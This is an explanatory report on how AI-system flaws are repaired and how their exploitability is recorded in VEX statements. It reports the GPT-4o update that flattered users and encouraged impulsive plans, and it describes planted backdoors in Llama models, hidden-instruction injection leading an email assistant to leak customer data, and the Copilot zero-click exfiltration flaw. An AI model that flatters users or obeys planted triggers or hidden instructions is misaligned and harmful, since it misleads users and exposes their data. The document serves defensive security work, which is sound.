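A patch for one kind of flaw may also do little against another. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested Arif and colleagues' prefix method on models with a planted backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In 17 of 20 tests on a Llama model, the backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. Arif and colleagues had not designed the method for backdoors, so this result shows its limited scope more than a failure at its intended task.

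Gao and colleagues' method changes the model's weights and needs only one reported failure. It measures how strongly each word in the reported prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer, and treats the most influential words as the suspected trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those words, while penalising changes to its answers to harmless requests. The attack success rate on the Llama model fell from above 90% to 5% or less in all 20 tests, whereas ordinary fine-tuning never got it below 78%. Accuracy on the users' own tasks fell by at most five percentage points.

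This is the best evidence so far that someone other than the model's original maker can repair a backdoor. But the method requires access to the weights and an example of a failure that contains the trigger. A backdoor that nobody has noticed stays in place, and so might a second one with a different trigger.

### What a repair test has to include

A general test such as MMLU can miss the damage a patch does. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) studied four methods that change a model's internal signals while it runs. It started from harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, another model wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts had the same structure as the original request, and five reused its key words. A good patch should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

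Patching Llama-3.1-8B with a method called CAST raised its refusal rate on the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. The worst case was a less selective method on a small Gemma model, where that share fell from 98.8% to 28.4%.

A repair can also lower a model's general ability even though the model still answers most harmless prompts. One method made a small Qwen model refuse 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answer 94.2% of the harmless ones, but lowered its MMLU score by almost five points. A repair test therefore needs both a general test and a set of harmless prompts close to the flaw. For the email assistant, these prompts would be ordinary emails with words such as "send" and "forward". A patch that trains Q to ignore hidden instructions might also make it ignore a customer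 who asks for a form to be sent to a new address.

Some repairs can avoid side effects by design. Glitch tokens are units of text that a model handles badly. *GlitchPatch* (2026) replaces them with other tokens before the text reaches the model, and repaired 85% of them on average across ten models. Text without a listed token reaches the model unchanged, so the repair can't affect it. An exploitability statement could reasonably mark the repaired tokens as "fixed". This works because someone can list the inputs that cause the problem, which nobody can do for hidden instructions.

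If an attack never worked on the old version, its failure on the new one is not evidence of a fix. The tester should run the same attacks on both versions and then add new ones, since a patch may block only the wordings its makers knew about.

### Repairs around the model

A filter is often the quickest repair because the deployer can install it without changing the model. How much it disrupts the service depends on how much harmless text it blocks. If the insurer receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, 100 emails a day go unanswered.

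Changing what the program lets the model do gives stronger evidence that a flaw is fixed. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined code repairs for flaws that arise when an application acts on a model's output. The median repair changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in the software around language models, but repairs normally touched just one file. They are therefore still manageable, and they come as ordinary releases with version numbers.

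The insurer could build version 1.5 of the email assistant this way. The program would send messages only to the policyholder's address on record, which the model can't change, and would let the model read only that policyholder's claim. The insurer could then turn automatic sending back on. A hidden instruction might still trigger a message, but the message could not carry one customer's medical records to a stranger.

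The status depends on how the insurer defined the flaw. INS-2026-07 covers any action the user did not request, including an unwanted email to a policyholder, so version 1.5 is still affected. The insurer could create a narrower identifier, INS-2026-09, for hidden text that makes a product send customer data to someone with no right to it. For that flaw, version 1.4 is "affected" and version 1.5 is "fixed", and the action for version 1.4 is to update.

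If the insurer instead made the change through a setting, "not affected while the limits are on" would describe the situation better than "fixed".

### Hosted models

A deployer of a hosted model usually can't retrain or patch it, and may not know when the provider does. A general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different weights over time. Many providers also offer dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which are meant to stay the same. Test results stay valid longer for a snapshot, but its flaws also remain, and the provider may still change the filters around it. When the provider retires the snapshot, the deployer has to move to another model, and the old test results no longer apply.

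#### The Copilot repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted assistant that can search a customer's emails and files. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that CVE-2025-32711 could have let an attacker extract that data without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs researchers found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May. Those dates come from *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a forum post that relays press reports. Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything.

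The CVE record does not reliably show whether the flaw still exists. The copy at GCVE (2025) lists the version as "-", with no fixed version or repair date, and in November 2026 it still gave the status as "affected". A tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service, but a scanner that ignored the tag and matched on the product's name would report the flaw to every Copilot customer indefinitely.

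Microsoft's advisories for later flaws are clearer. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a machine-readable file from May 2026, lists Copilot's Business Chat as "fixed", with no customer action required. Microsoft used the same explanation for CVE-2026-42824. But the file for CVE-2026-26129 gives no product version or repair date and doesn't specify whether Microsoft changed the model, a filter or other code, so "fixed" here means that the provider has declared the problem solved.

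Customers could not have prevented the 2025 flaw, but good records would have helped them judge their exposure. A customer could have kept the activity logs and recorded when it turned Copilot on, which employees had it, and which mailboxes and files Copilot could search. After the disclosure, the customer could have searched the logs from the first day of use to the end of May, since it didn't know the exact day of the repair. It could then have issued a "fixed" statement for the service from 11 June 2025 onwards, citing Microsoft's advisory as evidence.

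A customer could also have tried the published attack on a test account with invented data. If the attack failed, that would have been weak evidence of a fix, because the old version was gone and nobody outside Microsoft could confirm that the same test would have worked on it.

#### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

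Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that each looked helpful. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. A retrained release can therefore introduce a flaw while improving on every test its maker runs.

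Withdrawing the update worked quickly because OpenAI still had the previous version. A VEX statement would list the withdrawn update as "affected", with a return to the previous version as the action. The restored version is "not affected" by whatever the update introduced, since it came first. If the statement covers the GPT-4o service, "fixed" also makes sense from about 29 April. Neither "not affected" nor "fixed" means that the restored version never flatters users, and OpenAI says only that its answers are more balanced.

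Customers had little information at the time. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, and it did not announce this one in advance. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations.

A company whose staff used ChatGPT for advice could have noticed the change with a small test. It could have written 50 prompts that each described a bad plan, given them to the model every day, and recorded how many plans the model endorsed each day. If that number had risen from five to 20 on 25 April, the company would have had good reason to warn its staff before OpenAI acted. The same test could have confirmed the rollback on 29 April, because the company would have had results from before, during and after the flaw to compare.

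### Open models

The deployer of an open model controls when its weights change, so nobody else can silently break or repair them. This also means that repairs don't reach deployers automatically. Suppose the lab finds that someone planted a backdoor in B by poisoning its training data. The lab retrains B without the poisoned text and publishes the result under a new commit, `d4e5f6a`, which it can call "fixed" for this backdoor. But F and Q do not change, because they are separate files that the software firm and the volunteer made from the old B.

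For the repair to reach the insurer, four parties have to act:

| Maintainer | Work | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Retrain B without the poisoned data and test it | B at `a1b2c3d` is affected. Move to `d4e5f6a`, which is fixed. |
| Software firm | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new B and test the result | F at `b2c3d4e` is affected. Move to `e5f6a7b`, which is fixed. |
| Volunteer | Quantize the new F and test the copy | Q at `c3d4e5f` is affected. Move to `f6a7b8c`, which is fixed. |
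| Insurer | Test the new Q in both products, install it and update the AI-BOM | The current releases of both products are affected. The next releases are fixed. |

The firm also has to check that its office documents don't contain the same poisoned text.

If the volunteer has lost interest, the insurer can quantize the new F itself. If the software firm does nothing, the insurer can't repeat the fine-tuning, because it doesn't have the documents the firm used. It could apply the method of Gao and colleagues to the old F and then quantize the result, but only if it can get the full weights and has seen the trigger work. Otherwise it would have to restrict what its products can do or choose another model. Until it has done one of these things, "affected" is the right status, even if the lab has published repaired releases.

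The lab could also delete the old B from Hugging Face. That would stop new downloads but would not remove existing copies of B, F or Q. It could also make tracing harder, because people use the repository's history to work out which commits have the flaw. It would be better to leave the record up with a clear warning and, if the weights are too dangerous to share, remove only those.

### A checkable statement of repair

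VEX formats don't define what evidence a "fixed" status needs for a model. The proposal here, based on the cases above, is that a reader should be able to tell exactly which system the author tested, repeat the test, and know when the result stops applying. The table applies this to two of the insurer's repairs, with invented test results.

| Item | New Q, without the backdoor | Email assistant 1.5, with sending limits |
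|---|---|---|
| **Flaw** | The backdoor in B at `a1b2c3d` | INS-2026-09 |
| **Model** | File hash of the new Q, with F at `e5f6a7b` and B at `d4e5f6a` as ancestors | Any model |
| **Configuration** | 4-bit format, no adapters | Messages go only to the policyholder's address on record. The model can read only that policyholder's claim. |
| **Test** | 200 prompts with the trigger, on the old and new Q, and 200 similar harmless prompts | A script replaces the model. It tries 50 times to read another customer's claim and 50 times to send data to a stranger. |
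| **Result** | The backdoor worked 30 times on the old Q and never on the new one. The new Q answered 197 harmless prompts, against 198 for the old one. | All 100 attempts succeeded in version 1.4 and none in version 1.5. |
| **Lapses if** | The file changes, someone adds an adapter, or the lineage turns out to be wrong | Someone changes the sending code, the model's access to claims, or who can edit addresses |

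For the new Q, the test alone would not justify "fixed", since a clean result only puts an upper limit on how often the backdoor might still work. The main evidence is the lineage, which shows that the lab removed the cause. If the software firm had instead patched the old F until the trigger stopped working, the same test result would support only "affected", with a much lower success rate.

The second test instead assumes the worst about the model. The script behaves like a model that obeys every hidden instruction, so the test measures only whether the program stops it. The result therefore still holds if the insurer later replaces Q. It would not hold if the fix were a filter or an add-on, because the effect of either depends on the model behind it.

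For a hosted model, the snapshot name takes the place of the file hash. If there is no snapshot, the deployer can record the model's name, the date and the answers to a fixed set of prompts, and repeat those prompts on a schedule. The statement should lapse when the provider announces an update, retires the snapshot or changes its filters, or when the answers change noticeably without an announcement. The status should then go back to "under investigation" until somebody repeats the test.

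## Can exploitability be worked out for each deployment automatically?

The "fixed" statement for email assistant 1.5 depends on who the program may write to and which claims the model may read. The insurer knows both because it built the product, but a supplier that sold the same assistant to a thousand companies would know neither. If each customer could switch ten tools on or off, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, even before counting differences in who can send the assistant mail, and no single statement could be accurate for all of them.

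Deployers can write their own statements, but a company with thousands of findings will want to automate most of the work. CISA's rules allow this, letting authors derive VEX information from SBOMs, vulnerability management systems and records of software changes. NTIA lists operators, alongside vendors and integrators, among those who can supply details such as workarounds. Practice is well behind the rules. *Signal in the Noise* (2026), from the open-source security group OpenSSF, describes VEX as "more like a promise than a practice".

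Recent proposals would automate the work by monitoring a system while it runs, adding fields that describe where it runs, or signing claims about how its parts were made.

### Monitoring the system while it runs

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, treat a flaw as exploitable only if three conditions hold. The faulty component must be present, the system must use it while running, and the environment must permit the attack. Their pipeline checks this in six steps:

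1. Before the system starts, software records its container images, model hashes, prompt versions, tool addresses and security rules. It signs the record, which includes an AI-BOM.
2. A small monitoring program runs beside the system and logs the libraries it loads, the connections it opens, the tools it calls and the privileges it has.
3. The pipeline matches the listed components to public vulnerability databases by purl or by the older kind of identifier.
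4. For each match, it compares what an attacker would need with the log and the security rules, and chooses a status.
5. It writes a CSAF file with the CVE identifier, the status and a hash of the evidence, and signs it.
6. It runs the system again from the signed record and checks that the same statement comes out.

The researchers' example is an AI agent with a flaw in the library that its tools use to make web requests. An attack needs an outgoing connection, so if a network rule blocks all such connections, the pipeline writes "not affected". If the same agent runs elsewhere and the log shows its tools contacting outside servers, the pipeline writes "affected". An ordinary scanner would report the flaw in both places.

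This could help with the insurer's claims sorter, where a change to the accepted file formats can make a "not affected" statement false without changing the version number. If the signed record includes the list of formats, the edited sorter no longer matches the record, and software can reopen the finding. The monitoring adds 8.4% to running time on average.

To evaluate the pipeline, Radanliev and colleagues collected about 10,000 component entries. Some 62% came from real container images and public SBOM collections, and the researchers generated the rest. The entries produced 6,120 labelled cases, of which 41% were "affected" and 59% "not affected". The researchers then compared matching on components alone with a version that also used the AI-BOM and the logs:

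| Measure | Meaning | Component matching alone | With AI-BOM and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of cases reported as affected that carry that label | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | Share of cases labelled affected that the method reports | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 | `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)` | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The figures are averages over five rounds of testing, so the F1 scores don't exactly match the formula.

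### What the 0.93 measures

Radanliev and colleagues had no independent list of which flaws an attacker could exploit, so they used the pipeline's own rules to label a case "affected" when the rules found a matching component and the log showed that the attack's conditions were met. They trained two standard machine-learning methods on the AI-BOM and the same kinds of log data, and scored them by how well they reproduced these labels. A score of 0.93 therefore means that the methods usually reproduced the rules' labels. Reproducing a wrong label would also raise the score.

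The comparison with component matching has the same problem. Component matching was bound to do worse because the labels depend on what happened at run time, which it doesn't use. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour their own approach, and they present the results as evidence of feasibility, not real-world accuracy.

Twelve specialists also independently reviewed 250 statements. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This shows that experts answer the question fairly consistently, but kappa doesn't measure whether the specialists agreed with the pipeline. The panel came from Oxford, Cisco and two US agencies, and the paper's first two authors work at Oxford and Cisco.

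How the pipeline handles missing evidence is a more practical problem. When the researchers deleted 10% to 30% of the logged events in one test, the rules leaned towards "not affected". The paper describes this as conservative and a "reliable safety floor", but it is risky for a deployer, because a real flaw could disappear from the list of things to fix if the monitoring program crashes. The pipeline assigns only three of the four VEX statuses. It should use the fourth, "under investigation", whenever the log has gaps.

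Even a complete log can mislead, because it covers only the monitoring period. If nobody uploads a spreadsheet during the week the insurer monitors a product, the log will show that the spreadsheet library never ran, but a customer could upload one the following Monday. A firewall rule is much better evidence, since it blocks a connection whether or not anyone has tried to make one. In the study, 28% of the matched vulnerabilities needed an outgoing connection, and an enforced rule can establish that these aren't exploitable for as long as it stays in place. The pipeline would be more trustworthy if it wrote "not affected" only on such evidence and used the logs to set priorities. Radanliev and colleagues list attack paths that didn't run during monitoring among their limitations.

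Another of the paper's main results is that adding the AI-BOM and logs changed the status in 31% of AI-specific cases, but the paper doesn't make clear what those cases are. One passage applies the figure to AI-specific components, such as models, prompts and tools, which can't be right if, as another passage reports, only 17% of those components had a known vulnerability. Elsewhere the 31% refers to vulnerabilities in those components. But the paper also reports that component matching flagged all of these vulnerabilities and that 54% turned out not to be exploitable, which would make the share 54%. Many statuses plausibly change once somebody looks at how a system runs, but the 31% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

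The main scores have a similar problem. The paper reports the same precision, recall and F1 for language models fine-tuned on 2,000 SBOM entries, which seems to be a separate experiment.

None of these results covers flaws in weights. Every case began with a component that matched a CVE entry, and NVIDIA argues that weaknesses in models don't fit the CVE definition. Radanliev and colleagues exclude poisoned training data unless it leads to something that executes at run time, and leave hostile prompts to future work. The pipeline produced identical statements in 100 repeat runs because it ignored what the model wrote. That is sensible for a flaw in a web library, but not for a model that follows hidden instructions, because that flaw appears in what the model writes.

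### Adding context by hand

A severity score doesn't account for where the faulty software runs. Devashri Datta, an independent security researcher, wants to add that context to VEX. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* uses two software flaws to explain her proposal. One scores 9.8 out of 10 and lets an attacker run code on an office analytics dashboard. The other scores 5.2 and affects how a delivery robot in a public warehouse checks data from its sensors. A team that fixes flaws in order of severity would start with the dashboard, although the robot could injure somebody.

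Datta's proposal has two parts. The first, the Safety Relevance Interpretation Layer (SRIL), adds four kinds of information to each finding. The entries below are ones that a security team might plausibly make:

| Field | Dashboard | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety domain | None | Safety-critical sensor module |
| Stage of the AI lifecycle | Not applicable | Use of the trained model |
| Consequence | Stolen or altered business data | Injury to a passer-by |
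| Exploitability in context | Only office staff can reach it | Members of the public can get near the sensors |

These entries produce a "safety-adjusted" priority. The second part, AIVEX, would record this information in a machine-readable extension of CycloneDX's VEX format, with fields for a model's origin, its exposure to attack while in use, its safety domain and its lifecycle stage. The result is a decision such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor".

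AIVEX could fill a gap in VEX, whose statuses don't show how much harm a successful attack would do. The insurer had to work out that a leak of medical records was worse than a misleading summary. But the automation begins only after a person has made the difficult judgments, and SecurityWeek describes the annotation as a manual effort for the security team. Those judgments could easily be wrong. In the example, if the dashboard shares a network with the server that controls the robots, an attacker who takes over the dashboard may be able to reach every robot in the warehouse, and "None" would be the wrong entry for the dashboard's safety domain.

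There is little evidence of adoption. Datta told SecurityWeek that the software company Flexera had adopted SRIL and would ship it the following week, and that Anchore, which makes the Grype scanner, would include it in its next version. Datta also said the CycloneDX working group had AIVEX "under active consideration".

Flexera's claim has some support. *Configuring Safety Relevance Metadata Using Custom Fields and CycloneDX Export*, from the Flexera brand Revenera, explains how customers can record a component's safety class, the analysis behind it and the component's owner. Staff fill in all three by hand, none is specific to AI, and Revenera says its product doesn't judge whether a component is safety-critical. The export uses CycloneDX's general-purpose properties. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* provides these for information it doesn't officially support,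 so anyone can use them without the working group's approval.

For Anchore, the public evidence is a guest post on its website in which Datta herself explains SRIL. The post describes Anchore's general approach as supporting the model but doesn't announce a feature. No public CycloneDX document appears to confirm the working group's interest. In September 2026, Datta was still looking for a place for the safety fields. In *Safety Relevance Metadata for Automotive / Functional-Safety SBOMs*, a message to a car software mailing list, she described her work with CycloneDX, SPDX and other groups as "discussions and proposals". A list member named Sara suggested first taking the idea to a technical committee.

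ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published Datta's full explanation on 26 August, in *Moving Beyond Severity Scores* (Datta, 2026), and a case study on 1 September, in *Improving Software Supply Chain Governance in a Safety-Critical Enterprise* (Datta, 2026). Only members can read them. Datta's freely available descriptions don't give the weights behind the safety-adjusted priority, so two companies could enter the same facts and get different rankings. For now, AIVEX is best treated as a list of useful questions to ask about a finding.

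### Signing claims about how a model was made

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, are concerned with whether a deployer can believe the AI-BOM in the first place. Their Trusted AI Bill of Materials is a set of signed claims, each tied to a hash of the thing it describes. For a model that a company trains and puts to use, the claims link up like this:

```text
training data + training code      ->  trained system
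trained system                     ->  weights
weights + settings                 ->  configuration
configuration + code that runs it  ->  deployed system
```

Each piece of code has its own SBOM with known CVE identifiers, so a flaw in the training code can be traced to the weights and then to the deployed system.

This can reveal a risk that the insurer's own SBOMs would miss. Suppose the software firm used PyTorch 2.5.1 to train F, and the email assistant runs Q with software that doesn't include PyTorch. The assistant is correctly listed as "not affected" by the PyTorch flaw, with the justification "component not present". But the firm may have opened a doctored file during training, and an attacker could then have altered F. A TAIBOM record would connect the flaw to F's weights. It wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with them, but the insurer would know to ask the firm which files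 it had opened.

A signature shows who made a claim and whether the files have changed since. If poisoned pages were already in a dataset when the lab signed it, the signature would still be valid. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure" and that their approach assumes honest data providers and signing authorities. Signatures are still useful once somebody discovers the poisoning, because people can then use the dataset's hash to identify the models trained on it.

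For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks as a compromise, but a sample can easily miss a small change. If it covers 1% of the blocks and an attacker later alters ten, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that the sample includes none of them.

The design is less developed on how a flaw in one component should affect trust in the models derived from it. If the lab found that B's training data was poisoned, somebody would have to withdraw the claims about the data, and then those about B, F and Q. Safronov and colleagues leave that procedure to future work. Until it exists, every signature on F could still pass its check after the lab had disowned B's training data. The design also has no rule for how much to doubt a derived model when its base model is in doubt, even though fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor without removing it.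 The paper's four use cases don't include a fine-tune or a quantized copy, but the software firm could probably record B's weights as an input to F, because the scheme treats weights as a kind of data.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with other formats by listing features, and report no measurements of speed, cost or accuracy. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SPDX, which they criticise for treating datasets as ordinary files even though it already had its Dataset profile and `trainedOn` relationship. TAIBOM's main advantage is its signatures, but the AIBoMGen platform has shown that a signed file in the existing CycloneDX format can do a similar job.

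### The email assistant under each proposal

Suppose researchers disclose a flaw in the library that the email assistant uses to open web pages linked in messages. To exploit it, an attacker has to make the assistant connect to a hostile server. The insurer has turned link opening off, and its firewall lets the assistant reach only the mail server. The table shows what one could conclude from each proposal about this flaw, a backdoor planted in B, and the general tendency to obey hidden instructions.

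| Proposal | Flaw in the link library | Backdoor planted in B | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radanliev and colleagues | "Not affected", because the library never runs and the firewall blocks the attack | Nothing without an identifier to match | Nothing without an identifier to match |
| Datta | A low priority, if staff record the firewall correctly | A high priority, if staff record that Q comes from B and handles medical records | A high priority, if staff record that outsiders can send it mail |
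| Safronov and colleagues | The assistant contains the library, with no view on whether the flaw matters | Q descends from B, if every party signed its step | Nothing, because the weakness isn't tied to one component |

Monitoring gives the most useful answer for the link library, and the firewall rule is its strongest part. The signed chain is the most useful for the backdoor because it finds the product. Neither shows whether the secret phrase still works on Q. Datta's fields help the insurer decide what to deal with first, but only after something else has found the product.

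The insurer could get more from the monitoring approach by writing its own rule for a model flaw. For INS-2026-09, which covers hidden text that leaks customer data, the rule might be:

```text
INS-2026-09 affects a product if
    outsiders can put text in front of the model
and (the model can read other customers' data
     or the program can send to an address not on record)
```

Software can check all three facts in the product's settings and permissions whenever someone changes them. Version 1.4 of the email assistant meets the rule, but version 1.5 doesn't. The check doesn't need to run the model, so the same settings and permissions always give the same result.

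A rule like this is probably the most that automation can offer for model flaws today, and it has two weaknesses. Somebody has to list every route by which data could leave, and missing one, such as an image that loads from the web, would produce a false "not affected". The permissions also have to be machine-readable. Radanliev and colleagues record tool addresses and network rules, and their companion schema in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds run-time details to CycloneDX, but neither has a standard field for "may read only one customer's claim".

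### When only testing will do

Some products need the permissions that expose them to the flaw. If an assistant's job is to write to strangers about customers' claims, the rule will always mark it "affected", and the insurer will want to know how often attacks succeed. Software can test this too, and AI agents can increasingly carry out the attacks.

Such tests are much better at proving that a flaw is exploitable than at proving that it isn't. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave AI agents known software vulnerabilities and two hours to turn each into a working attack. The best agent succeeded on 157 tasks, and other agents succeeded on 82 more, for a total of 239. A deployer who relied on the best agent alone and treated its failures as "not affected" would have been wrong about at least those 82 flaws. Each agent had one attempt per task, and more attempts might have raised the total. The paper recommends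 that defenders use such agents to set priorities, but warns against treating today's failures as lasting protection. A practitioner quoted in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) said that "it's actually very, very hard to prove a negative" and that there is no way to confirm a VEX statement.

The amount of testing grows with the number of setups. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examines whether website flaws remain exploitable when an attacker has to go through an AI agent. It uses three commercial agents and three designs for the tools those agents call. Testing every combination would take nine setups, so the researchers test five instead, a starting setup and four others that each change either the agent or the tool design. They repeat each agent task five times, with limits of 30,000 tokens and five minutes per attempt.

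Five repeats are reasonable for comparing setups across many tasks but too few for clearing one product. If all five attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 45%, far above what the insurer got from 300 attempts. Under the same limits, 300 attempts would use up to 9 million tokens and 25 hours of running time, although many could run at once. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the tokens would cost up to $45. Testing every three months, as the expiry date on the insurer's statement requires, would cost up to $180 a year for each product and flaw.

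The computing is therefore affordable, and most of the cost is people's time. Somebody has to build a copy of the assistant with invented customers, write attacks tailored to it, and decide which of the resulting emails count as failures. The most important test uses a skilled tester who adapts to the product's defences, which costs even more.

It would be wasteful for every deployer to do all of this alone. The lab that publishes B knows the model best, and everyone who uses B needs the attacks, so the lab could write them once and release them with a script that scores the answers. A supplier that sells a finished assistant could run them on the default settings and publish the result. Each deployer would then pay only for testing its own changes. As with AI-BOMs, the lab and the supplier have little reason to spend the money, and here a bad result could also drive customers away. Large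 buyers could make such tests a condition of purchase. A small company that can't afford a tester will usually do better to remove the assistant's permission to send, since giving up that feature makes the testing unnecessary.
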